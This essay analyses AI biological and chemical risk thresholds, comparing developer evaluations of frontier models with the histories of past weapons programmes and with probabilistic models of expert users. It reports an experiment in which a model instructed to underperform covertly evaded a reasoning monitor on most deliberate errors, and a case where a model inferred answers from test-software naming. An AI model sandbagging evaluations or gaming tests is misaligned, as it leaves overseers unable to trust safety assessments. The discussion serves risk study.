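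A narrower form of the objection still applies, because Anthropic chose the precautions at its own discretion and no threshold required them. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that developers commit in advance to warning levels below the final threshold, based on measures such as how quickly people finish a task or how often they have to correct the model. Its author admits lacking the expertise to define the levels. OpenAI's High level of 2023 was a rough version of the idea, since a model's ability to help create even a weak novel threat was enough to hold back its release.

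Anthropic has since reached the same conclusions about other models. It treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities. It also places Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, between those thresholds "with some uncertainty", and gave the public version the same biological safeguards as before.

### OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold

OpenAI relies much more on test scores. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, the company rates Astra as High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity. It expects several obstacles to stand between a model and the Critical threshold in biology and chemistry, including creative ideas and the design of new pathogens. Four tests address the design problem. In each, the model has to predict results from unpublished experiments:

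| What the model predicts | Score that would be a warning | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered versions of a harmless virus will assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| How well viruses and host cells interact | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How a virus of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | Not given |

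Where OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra, trained not to refuse, the score given is the better of the two results. Astra didn't reach any of the four marks, so OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical.

The marks are provisional. OpenAI chose the marks for three of the tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says that setting them was difficult. On the first test, Astra easily beat the free protein model that Anthropic also uses for comparison, which scores 0.29. Anthropic would have counted a similar result as notable on its own version of the test, but OpenAI set its mark about twice as high as the free model's score. The two versions give the model different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. Even so, developers can draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of performance, depending on where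 they set the mark.

The tests cover only part of what the Critical threshold describes. None requires the model to produce new ideas, and Anthropic's reviewers found that doing so was one of Mythos 5's main weaknesses. The model also works alone in the tests, although it could reach the threshold by helping an expert. All four tests are in biology, which OpenAI uses as an indicator for chemistry.

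OpenAI is retiring two older tests, last reported in Astra's card, because their results could mislead. In one, the model had to find the only working protein among five candidates without being told how many worked. Some versions of the model inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that there was only one. In the other, a computer model graded the answers, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to imitate that model's mistakes. The replacement tests compare predictions with experimental results.

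### How refusals change a score

A model that refuses a question gets the same simple score as one that does not know the answer. For example, GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for biology and drug development, has the same weights as Astra and received no additional training, according to Infobae (2026), a news site that reported on OpenAI's card of 30 October. OpenAI changed only which requests the model answers and who may use it. The model is available to approved organisations and, like Astra, is rated High and not Critical in biology and chemistry.

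OpenAI gave both models 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical laboratory knowledge involved in creating biological threats. Astra refused 29.2% of the time and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the time. Their scores depend heavily on what happens to the refused questions:

| Treatment of refusals | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Leave out | About 86% | About 84% |
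| Count as correct | 90.0% | 85.0% |

OpenAI's card for Astra confirms the model's two published scores, while those for GPT-Rosalind-6 come from Infobae. The middle row follows from the other two. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, and counting refusals as correct added 16. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 47 correctly, and counting refusals added 4. Leaving out the refusals gives 38/44 (86%) for Astra and 47/56 (84%) for GPT-Rosalind-6, which reduces the difference between them from 15 percentage points to about 2.

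Both models have the same weights, so their underlying knowledge should be the same. If they answered every question, their score could not be much below 78.3%, GPT-Rosalind-6's score with refusals counted as wrong, or much above 85.0%, its score with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI's threshold for this test, based on expert performance, is 80%, so it is unclear whether the model would have reached it by answering everything. OpenAI takes the cautious approach of counting refusals as correct. Astra's adjusted score of 90% was probably a little too high, because GPT-Rosalind-6 seems to have answered a few of the questions Astra refused incorrectly.

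SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks and tests models for OpenAI, leaves refused questions out of its scores. This can skew the scores, because models tend to refuse the most hazardous questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest. On SecureBio's World Class Bio test, OpenAI first reported 61.6% for Astra, compared with 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Infobae reports that OpenAI later lowered Astra's figure to 59.2% because Astra had used web search and the other models had not. OpenAI's summary does not describe what the questions cover, so the result shows little more than that the newer model did worse on this test.

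Refusals matter less on the virology troubleshooting test that Chan and colleagues describe. Mythos 5 scored 56%, and Astra scored 55.8% when OpenAI ran the test and 57.8% when SecureBio did. All three scores are well above those of the human virologists and the best earlier model in Chan and colleagues' review. But the test measures practical help with existing methods, so both developers use it for their thresholds on known threats.

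A model might also answer incorrectly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. The experiment makes low scores somewhat less reassuring, although it does not show that Astra underperforms without instructions.

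### How much outsiders have checked

SecureBio tested Astra before release with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, including a version trained not to refuse. According to OpenAI, Astra improved most on longer tasks. On six tasks that required rebuilding a published biological AI model, it reached 83% of the original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measured specific abilities, and as far as OpenAI's account shows, SecureBio did not give a separate opinion on whether Astra met the Critical threshold.

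SecureBio has also tested safeguards, which are separate from ability. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. In a report on another OpenAI release, SecureBio considered the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning a critical concern, partly because it had not tested how easily a determined user could bypass the safeguards.

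Anthropic also involved outsiders. Deloitte's panel questioned Mythos 5, external experts graded the trials, and the company Dyno Therapeutics scored the sequence designs, but Anthropic itself decided what the results meant for CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, another LessWrong post, examines how Anthropic made the same decision about the later model. The reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but note that the decision may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the biological and chemical risks. They recommend letting an outside organisation see the unpublished evidence and publish its own conclusions, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports.

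The reviewers also suspect that the sequence-design test underestimates the model, because they think the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. A larger budget might well raise the model's score, but it would probably not change the decision, because Anthropic ruled out CB-2 based on the model's weak ideas and poor judgement, which this test does not measure. The reviewers' agreement adds only limited assurance, because they worked from public evidence, most of which Anthropic had selected and summarised.

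SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous biological abilities are harder to observe and measure than dangerous cyber abilities. For example, according to OpenAI's card, testers could run Astra's cyberattacks against real software to see whether they worked, but they judged Astra's biological abilities from predictions about harmless substitutes.

### Evidence about transfer

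Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports that a system succeeded with one novel threat and then tried a different one. Anthropic came closest by testing both biology and chemistry, but different people took part in each trial, so its results cannot show whether those who did well in one field would do well in the other. All five teams in the biological trial chose the same broad class of agent, which limited the variety it covered.

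Experts in both biology and chemistry found that the model offered few new ideas, gave inconsistent estimates and made overconfident plans, although those who tested chemistry rated its help higher. These shared weaknesses probably come from the model rather than from either field, in which case they would also limit its help with other novel threats. But if a later model overcame them, its ability might improve for many threats at about the same time.

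OpenAI's results show that progress in one area does not guarantee progress in another. Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting software flaws, yet it scored almost the same on two of the biological design tests. GPT-Rosalind-6, however, improved in several fields at once. According to Infobae, it raised its predecessor's score from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry and from 16.7% to 37.7% in genomics. The predecessor had received extra training for biology, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, but GPT-Rosalind-6 had not. The gains therefore seem to come from a better general model, although OpenAI ran these tests itself and used the largest reasoning budget it had tried.

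A model's failure on the design tests may be more informative than a pass about whether it could help create other threats. If many novel biological threats require an ability that the model lacks, its failure is evidence that it could not help with any of them, while a pass leaves the other obstacles to each threat untested. This reasoning does not apply to threats that need no biological design, including most chemical ones, or to cases where the model's human partner or a specialised biological model can supply the missing ability.

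## What past weapons programmes show about moving from one threat to the next

Several states and one large cult have made biological or chemical weapons. Their histories include the laboratory work, production problems and years of organisation that developers' tests of AI models leave out, since those tests end with plans and predictions. Some of these groups tried to make several weapons in turn, so historians can examine whether those who succeeded once succeeded again.

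### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that tried to make both chemical and biological weapons in the first half of the 1990s. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

Most of what outsiders know about Aum Shinrikyo's biological work comes from a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The first edition, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), drew on interviews with senior members of the cult, some of them on death row. The second edition (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) added new information from insiders. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Philipp Bleek, a political scientist who worked on the early stages of the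 research, summarises the first edition.

The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had begun a doctorate in virology. From 1990 onwards, the cult worked seriously on two biological agents in several rounds and released large amounts of material in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, this harmed nobody, including the members who accidentally exposed themselves.

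All of these agents were already known, so the case has no bearing on novelty, but ability in chemistry did not carry over to biology here. At the study's launch, Danzig said that a trained person can follow a recipe to make a chemical weapon, whereas biology requires a "hands-on feel" for growing bacteria (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The head of the biological programme had studied viruses, not bacteria, so his skills may not have carried over even within biology.

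Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained a dangerous biological agent, and that several other obstacles would have stopped it if it had. As in the non-compensatory model, any one of these obstacles was enough to make failure likely. But Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task. A more careful group with the same money might have done better, and we can't tell from a single case how much each factor contributed.

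The cult worked on chemical and biological weapons in parallel, rather than mastering chemistry first, and came to rely on chemical weapons when the biological ones failed. Someone who knew in 1993 only about the biological failures might have wrongly concluded that the cult was incapable of a mass attack. The authorities knew too little to draw any conclusion. They didn't notice the releases of 1990, and when neighbours complained about a smell in 1993, the police collected samples but did not have them tested until after the attack on the underground.

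The cult also made small quantities of several other chemical agents to assassinate individuals. Bleek writes that all of these attempts failed, but this seems mistaken, because Japanese courts convicted members of using one of these agents to kill a man in December 1994. If so, the cult succeeded with at least two chemical agents.

### The Soviet programmes

The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted more than six decades and employed tens of thousands of people, according to Cross and Carus in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the programme included five military facilities, as well as nearly 50 institutes and production plants under civilian cover.

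*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) divides the programme into two generations. In the first, from about 1928, Soviet scientists worked on diseases that occur in nature. In the second, from about 1972, they tried to create new or enhanced strains by genetic engineering. The second generation therefore tested whether an organisation with decades of experience with known agents could move on to novel ones.

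Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University and has interviewed many former Soviet scientists, thinks the Soviet programme largely failed. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses her book and includes her reply to the reviewers. By her account, the programme turned various known agents into weapons, but in its last 20 years it produced no weapon based on a genetically engineered agent, even though the state had greatly expanded its staff, buildings and budget. Over those two decades at least, success with known agents was a poor predictor of success with novel ones.

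This conclusion depends on what counts as success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a biological weapon only if someone can deliver it and cause mass casualties, so a new agent that never left the laboratory would not qualify. One of the reviewers, Jacques Hymans, objects that an organisation can be extremely dangerous before it reaches that point. He notes that the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this was an accident with an agent still under development. Both can be right, because an organisation may be able to kill many people years before it has a weapon that an army would accept.

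Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, doubts that we can learn much about genetic engineering from the Soviet failure, because the programme was so badly run that he wonders how it produced anything useful. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself describes political interference, secrecy and scattered teams, and says that advances at the better facilities did not spread to the rest. A well-managed programme might have moved on to novel weapons, or done so sooner.

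Soviet chemists appear to have had more success in creating novel agents. From the 1970s, they developed a family of nerve agents that became known as Novichok, according to Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who worked in the programme and revealed it in the early 1990s. This is probably the best historical evidence that an organisation that has created one novel threat can create another in the same field. But the agents are closely related, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated agents would be.

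The Soviet Union also managed to move from chemistry to biology. Zilinskas writes that the army set up a Military Chemical Agency in 1925, whose director soon founded a small biological laboratory. In 1928 a secret decree put the agency in charge of a full biological programme. The decree also brought in the civilian health commissariat, which ran at least 35 institutes in subjects such as microbiology and epidemiology, so the agency did not have to rely on its chemists. Money and management carried over from the chemical programme, but the state found different scientists for the biological one, which a small group would have far less chance of doing.

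### Other states

The programmes of the United States, Iraq and South Africa each involved a different step beyond an earlier success. The outcomes in the table follow Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition of a weapon:

| Programme | Earlier success | Further step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Several types of biological bomb, tested in the open | A biological weapon that suited the armed forces | Not achieved in almost three decades |
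| Iraq | Chemical weapons, used in the war with Iran in the 1980s | A working biological weapon | Not achieved |
| South Africa | Assassination weapons | A biological weapon able to cause mass casualties | Not achieved, and not the programme's main task |

Like Aum Shinrikyo, Iraq succeeded in chemistry and failed in biology. The difficulty of biology is again one possible reason. Another is that the biological programme started with reasonably good scientists, but the regime soon replaced them with party loyalists.

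South Africa's programme is the closest case to the inference that OpenAI drew in 2023, from a weak threat to a catastrophic one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats the programme as a failure. Hymans points out that it did what the government mainly wanted, which was to supply death squads with weapons for assassinations. He accepts that it might have been incapable of more, but argues that a government with larger aims would have organised it differently. The case can't show whether success on a small scale leads to success on a large scale, because hardly anyone in the programme was attempting anything larger.

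The same problem affects most of the historical record. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries with biological weapons programmes since 1900. Most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never had an effective weapon. After the Second World War, most belonged to intelligence or security services and concentrated on assassination. Cross and Carus think states lost interest mainly because biological weapons had little military use. If they are right, many programmes stopped at a weak threat because nobody wanted a stronger one, so their history is only slight evidence that they couldn't have made one.

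### Few cases and many secrets

Only the Soviet Union and the United States, about 8% of the two dozen programmes, are known to have developed the means to spread biological agents on a large scale. Both produced several types of weapon, so two out of two programmes that had succeeded once had further success with known agents. That rate is far higher than 8%, but two cases are too few to estimate it precisely. Even if only 22% of such programmes succeeded again, there would be a 5% chance that both of these did.

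The two countries were also the richest and most powerful of their time, and their resources probably explain both the first success and the later ones. The first success could still be a leading indicator, as in the Rasch example, because an effective biological weapon was a sign that the state had the means to make more. But it would be a mistake to expect the same pattern from a small group that had succeeded once, perhaps by luck.

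Aum Shinrikyo and Iraq both failed at the step from chemistry to biology, while both steps within a field succeeded. These cases are too few to show by counting that ability carries over more easily within a field than between fields. If the type of step made no difference, two successes and two failures would still fall in this pattern one time in six, and including the Soviet move from chemistry to biology would weaken the contrast further. The argument that transfer is easier within a field therefore rests on explanations of why particular programmes succeeded or failed.

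Those explanations depend on incomplete records. The Soviet documents remain classified, and the officers who ran the programme have kept silent or denied that it was offensive. Zilinskas relied largely on scientists from the civilian branch, who were not cleared to know about top-level decisions. Foreign intelligence estimates were also unreliable. According to Cross and Carus, the Allies overestimated Germany's biological weapons in the Second World War and knew little about the extent of Japan's, and the United States later grossly underestimated the Soviet programme.

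Failures are particularly easy to miss. Japanese investigators concentrated on Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons because these had caused casualties, and apparently nobody questioned the leading members in detail about the biological ones until Danzig and colleagues did. A group that tried and failed without killing anyone might not appear in the record, which would make success seem more common than it was. Secrecy can also hide successes, especially assassinations that doctors mistook for natural deaths, so it is unclear whether the record overstates or understates success overall.

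### Hands-on knowledge

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of this history to tacit knowledge, the skills and habits that people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. Written instructions therefore contain only part of what a successful team knows. The paper gives two Soviet weapons as evidence, one based on anthrax and the other on smallpox. The production facilities received samples and extensive instructions from the institute that had designed the weapons, but their staff could not make either one until the designers came to help.

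Producing the anthrax weapon at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, took five years. Visiting scientists from the original institute filled the gaps in the local team's knowledge. Adapting the process to the new site then took three years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. The two teams worked for the same state on the same known agent, and the second had full documentation. If success was so hard to repeat under these conditions, an outsider seems unlikely to be able to repeat it from a written description alone.

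According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, this knowledge belongs to teams and organisations as well as individuals. Members of a team each know different parts of the work, so the team loses some of its knowledge when they separate. Aum Shinrikyo lost such knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security, according to one of the reviews in Eden and colleagues. Even the US government struggled in the early 2000s to reproduce a foam for its Trident missile warheads, partly because the specialists who used to make it had retired.

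Management also affects whether a weapons programme succeeds. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concludes that having the right information and experts did not guarantee success in past programmes, and that secrecy made matters worse by keeping people from sharing what they knew. Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University has long argued that threat assessments concentrate on technology and neglect the people and institutions that use it. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, she extends this criticism to AI tools for detecting secret weapons programmes. These tools analyse information that somebody has written down or measured, so they are of little use for judging a programme's tacit knowledge.

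These arguments concern transfer between teams more than transfer between threats. Stepnogorsk shows that documents did not transfer one team's ability to another, but it doesn't show that the original team would have struggled with a different weapon. A team that stays together can take its tacit knowledge into the next project, though how much of it remains useful depends on how similar the work is. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks scientists can't easily move between specialities such as virology and biochemistry.

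Her theory therefore predicts that an experienced team will do fairly well with a similar threat but poorly with a very different one, and that a new team will do poorly with either. This fits the Soviet successes with known agents and Aum Shinrikyo's failures in biology. But she developed the theory partly from these programmes, so the fit supports it less than a correct prediction about a new case would.

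### Whether AI can supply what was missing

None of these organisations had AI, and some researchers think it could now provide much of the knowledge they lacked. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. They point to people who carried out complex technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian far-right terrorist who made explosives for his 2011 attacks. They also argue that language models can put the important elements of success into words, and report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory task involving a known virus.

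The Norwegian case is weaker evidence about biology than about chemistry, because the terrorist, Anders Breivik, made explosives. Chemistry is also the field in which Aum Shinrikyo succeeded. Breivik advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he had an agent or could make one. The guidance from the three models is more relevant to biology, but Brent and McKelvey obtained it in conversations, and accurate advice doesn't establish that a person who followed it would succeed.

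Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people without the relevant training can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even perfect instructions don't give them laboratory skills. She accepts that AI may help experts find the cause of a problem, but says they would still have to test the solution themselves. In October 2025, Cross and Carus described the effect of AI on people with little or moderate skill as "untested and unproven". The results of the 2026 laboratory trial with novices, which came out later, are consistent with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view but too imprecise to settle the matter.

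The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes a position between these two. It suggests that the risks from AI may not be transformative, but that AI could still make tacit knowledge less of a barrier as laboratory work becomes more automated and standardised. Automation matters because it can replace some manual skills, which a chatbot can only describe.

Stepnogorsk gives a rough idea of what AI might and might not change. An AI system that knew everything the designers could put into words might have answered many of the local team's questions before anybody travelled. It could not have passed on skills the designers did not know they had. The three years spent adapting the process would have been harder to avoid, because that work depended on experiments at the site. A good AI system might still have reduced the number of experiments by suggesting which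 to try first.

If AI supplies an important part of the knowledge, past programmes may be a poor guide to how well success carries over from one threat to the next. The Soviet designers could work at only one site at a time, and their team's shared knowledge was lost if its members separated. A developer can give any number of users copies of a model with the same knowledge. A success that depended mainly on the model would therefore be easier for other people to repeat than the Soviet successes were. Such a success would also make success with a different threat more likely, but only if the model's contribution was useful for both threats and the new team could do the remaining work.

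## What changes when the user is a dedicated expert

Past weapons programmes depended on people who could do work that no document fully described. For novel threats, OpenAI gives this role to "an expert" in its High and Critical levels of 2023 and its Critical threshold of 2025. It doesn't say how long the expert keeps trying, or how much money and help they have. The idea of a dedicated expert, who pursues the harmful aim persistently and with resources, is therefore an assumption added to OpenAI's text.

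When OpenAI defined its Medium level in 2023, it seems to have had a less determined person in mind. It thought that helping experts create known threats carried limited risk because they "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". Their expertise means the model adds less to what they can do, and their reputation presumably matters because they have careers to lose. The prospect of losing a career would hardly deter someone who had already decided to make a weapon.

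OpenAI planned to test the model with tailored prompts, and to test versions with extra training for the particular misuse, so that its testers would see the worst case they knew of. Such tests show what a model can produce, but not what a persistent person could do with its answers.

### Zvi Mowshowitz's guess

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (Zvi, 2023), published three days after the framework, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the ability to create a novel threat is a sign of the ability to create a different, highly dangerous one. He did "not see much daylight here", and was "guessing" that a model that could do the first in OpenAI's evaluations could do the second "in the hands of a dedicated expert actor". He concluded that the two abilities belonged at the same level, whether High or Critical.

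Zvi doesn't argue for this guess. Elsewhere in the post, he says that no small team of testers can get as much out of a model as the internet will after its release, so developers should set thresholds with that in mind. This suggests a possible reason for the guess: the person who eventually misuses the model would be better at using it than the testers were, and that extra skill may offset the difficulty of creating a more dangerous threat.

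In the earlier Rasch model example, the severe threat was 3 units more difficult than the weak one. If a dedicated expert has 3 units more ability than OpenAI's testers, the severe threat is as hard for the expert as the weak one was for the testers. If the testers then succeed with the weak threat, the expert's chance of succeeding with the severe one rises from 20% to 51%, while the testers' own chance rises from 5.6% to 24%.

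The guess is therefore about as likely to be wrong as right, even on figures that favour it. Success with the weaker threat is also less informative when the user is an expert, because it multiplies the expert's chance of creating the severe threat by 2.5, compared with 4.3 for the testers. A strong user might have created the severe threat even with a model that failed the test.

### Who deserves the credit

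How much a joint success reveals about the model depends on how often similar experts succeed alone. The figures below are invented, and they assume that the model never spoils an attempt that would have worked without it:

| User | Chance of success alone | Chance with the model | Share of successes that needed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| Expert | 40% | 50% | 20% |

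The model raises the chance of success by about ten percentage points for both the novice and the expert. If the novice succeeds, the model almost certainly made the difference, but an expert who succeeds would probably have done so without it. The expert's success is therefore good evidence of what the expert and the model can do together, but poor evidence about the model itself.

If the same expert attempts another threat with the same model, there is no need to separate the expert's contribution from the model's, because both are still present. The separation matters once other people use the model or the expert switches to a different one.

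Anthropic's tests suggest that what a model helps someone achieve can depend heavily on the user. Anthropic reports that chemists who tested Mythos 5 found it could do more for users with more expertise. Three chemists later rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0, which means no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. All three rated the same model, so the gap must come from the chemists, their scenarios or their standards.

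The crop exercise suggests the opposite. With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialists. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams scored marginally higher than the three generalist teams, but graders could not reliably tell which plans the specialists had written. The best generalist team also beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Since the generalists came this close, the model probably supplied much of the specialist knowledge in their plans.

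Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But only five biologists took part, so at least four of the nine were the AI experts who worked with them, and who presumably could not have done the biology on their own. The exercise was also very small, with only five teams. Even if specialist knowledge made no difference, the two specialist teams would take the top two places one time in ten. Every team included a biologist with a PhD, so the exercise compared two kinds of expert and provides little evidence about novices.

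Whether help counts as uplift also depends on what the expert could do alone. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, but the wording of its Critical threshold includes no such baseline for experts. More generally, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the outcome is "net new", meaning the same kind of actor could not have achieved it at that scale or cost with existing tools.

A more capable user can do more alone, which leaves less room for uplift. If a dedicated expert can create a weak threat unaided, a model's help with it provides no uplift, at least in whether they succeed. Yet this person may be more likely than anyone else to go on to a severe threat, where the model could help substantially. A developer who measured only uplift on the weak threat would therefore underestimate the danger.

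### Judgement, skill and the limits of a speciality

An expert's most important contribution may be catching the model's mistakes. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught errors more often, while others carried them forward. Some errors are hard to see because the model presents all its figures with the same confidence. Mythos 5 did this whether it had found, estimated or invented them, and the chemists could tell which only by working them out again.

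Catching errors helps more in longer projects. Suppose that each step of a model's plan has a 10% chance of containing a fatal error, and that an expert catches four out of five such errors. A weak threat takes 10 steps and a severe one takes 30. All these figures are invented:

| User | Weak threat | Severe threat |
|---|---|---|
| Catches no errors | 35% | 4% |
| Expert who catches four in five | 82% | 55% |
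| The same expert, when 5 of the severe threat's 30 steps lie outside their speciality and they catch no errors there | 82% | 36% |

The severe threat is about eight times less likely to succeed than the weak one for a user who catches no errors, but only 1.5 times less likely for the expert. This smaller difference is the best argument for Zvi's guess, though he doesn't make it. If a severe threat mainly requires more of the same work, a good expert removes much of the difference. But if it includes even one step that neither the expert nor the model can do, the chance of success is zero.

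A specialist's success may therefore carry over to other threats within their speciality but not beyond it. The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had studied viruses but had to work with bacteria. A model could help experts work beyond their speciality. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median rating of 2, which on Anthropic's scale means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in adjacent fields. But experts are less able to notice when the model is wrong outside their own field. In the repeated crop exercise, specialists spotted a technical trade-off that the model had not flagged.

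All this evidence concerns written plans. Laboratory work also requires hands-on skills, which experts have mostly practised in their own field. A dedicated expert with enough money can hire people with the missing skills, as the Soviet state did when it moved from chemistry to biology. But if the expert has to work in secret, each recruit increases the risk of exposure.

Knowing about a particular threat in advance is a separate advantage. In the mirror-bacteria study, the model reached the right conclusions for Esvelt, who already knew about the threat, but not for biologists who didn't. This knowledge applies only to the threat in question, so an expert would lack the same advantage with the next one. Success by an expert without it would be better evidence of transfer, because the expert and the model would have found a danger that neither knew about at the start.

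Persistent questioning can make up for some of this. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 played down real obstacles until users challenged it, and then readily revised its plans. But a model that changes its answer whenever someone objects may also abandon a correct one, and Mythos 5 recovered poorly when testers pointed out its errors. The user still has to judge whether the new answer is better than the old one.

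### What persistence can and cannot do

Suppose a single attempt at creating a threat has a 5% chance of success. What happens over many attempts depends on where the 5% comes from. It may be luck, with the same 5% chance every time. Or there may be a one-in-ten chance that the system (the expert with the model) has the necessary ability, in which case half of its attempts succeed, and otherwise none do. Twenty attempts succeed at least once with these probabilities:

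Luck: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Ability: 0.1 × (1 − 0.5²⁰) ≈ 10%

| Number of attempts | If each has an independent 5% chance | If one system in ten has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

Persistence can overcome bad luck but not a missing ability. No number of attempts raises the second column above 10%.

The two cases also differ in how well one success predicts success with another threat of the same kind. If success is luck, the chance of creating the second threat within twenty attempts is 64% whether or not the first one succeeded. If success depends on ability, the first success proves that the system has it, and the chance of creating the second threat within twenty attempts rises from 10% to nearly 100%. With a persistent user, one success therefore reliably predicts another, provided that both threats need the same ability.

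For the step from a weak threat to a severe one, it matters at which stage the user is persistent. These figures come from the Rasch example, without any extra ability for the expert:

| Attempts allowed | Chance of the severe threat before any weak success | Chance after a weak success |
|---|---|---|
| One at each threat | 5.6% | 24% |
| One at the weak threat, twenty at the severe one | 21% | 54% |
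| Twenty at each threat | 21% | 22% |

If the first attempt at the weak threat succeeded and a dedicated expert then makes twenty attempts at the severe one, the chance of success is more than twice as high as with a single attempt. But if the expert needed up to twenty attempts at the weak threat and nobody knows how many failed, we learn almost nothing from the success, as in the earlier example of a developer's unreported attempts. Zvi's guess works best when testers succeed quickly and a more determined person later attempts the severe threat.

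If we assume the expert contributes enough, success with the weak threat becomes useless as a warning sign. For example, if the expert added 3 units of ability and made twenty attempts at the severe threat, the chance of success would rise only from 93% to 96% after testers succeeded with the weak threat. A developer who believed this should take precautions immediately instead of waiting for that result.

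Real attempts are rarely independent. Both experts and generalists found that Mythos 5.1 kept producing the same design however they worded their requests. If twenty attempts used only four different designs, and attempts with the same design always had the same result, the 64% chance of at least one success would fall to 19%. The authorities may also stop the project before the expert has made all twenty attempts. A 5% chance of this after each failure would alone reduce the 64% to 45%.

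On the other hand, people and models can learn from their attempts and acquire an ability they lacked at first. Anthropic tested this with its sequence-design task. Without any earlier reports, one of Mythos 5's eight attempts beat the best person. When Anthropic then gave the model scored reports from eight attempts by an earlier model, Mythos 5 improved on every measure except the accuracy of its predictions across the whole set of sequences. But it also had 24 hours instead of two and twice as much text to work with, so learning may not explain the whole improvement.

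Mythos 5 could see from the reports how well each earlier attempt had worked. A person trying to create a novel threat has no such scores and would have to build and test each design to find out. Persistence helps more if that person can tell good designs from bad ones. A model can make it easy to produce a hundred designs, but if an expert can test only five and each has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 23%. If the expert's judgement helps them choose designs with a 10% chance each, it rises to 41%.

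### How Anthropic changed the user it assumes

Anthropic has changed its mind about which user matters for novel weapons. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, according to Anthropic's record of its updates. A year later, the example was a smaller group with expert support. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains the earlier wording of CB-2, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the wording that version 3.3 introduced in May:

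| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team that uses the model | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist |
| What the model must do | Significantly help the team | Replace the specialist, so that the team can complete the work from design to deployment |
| Potential damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

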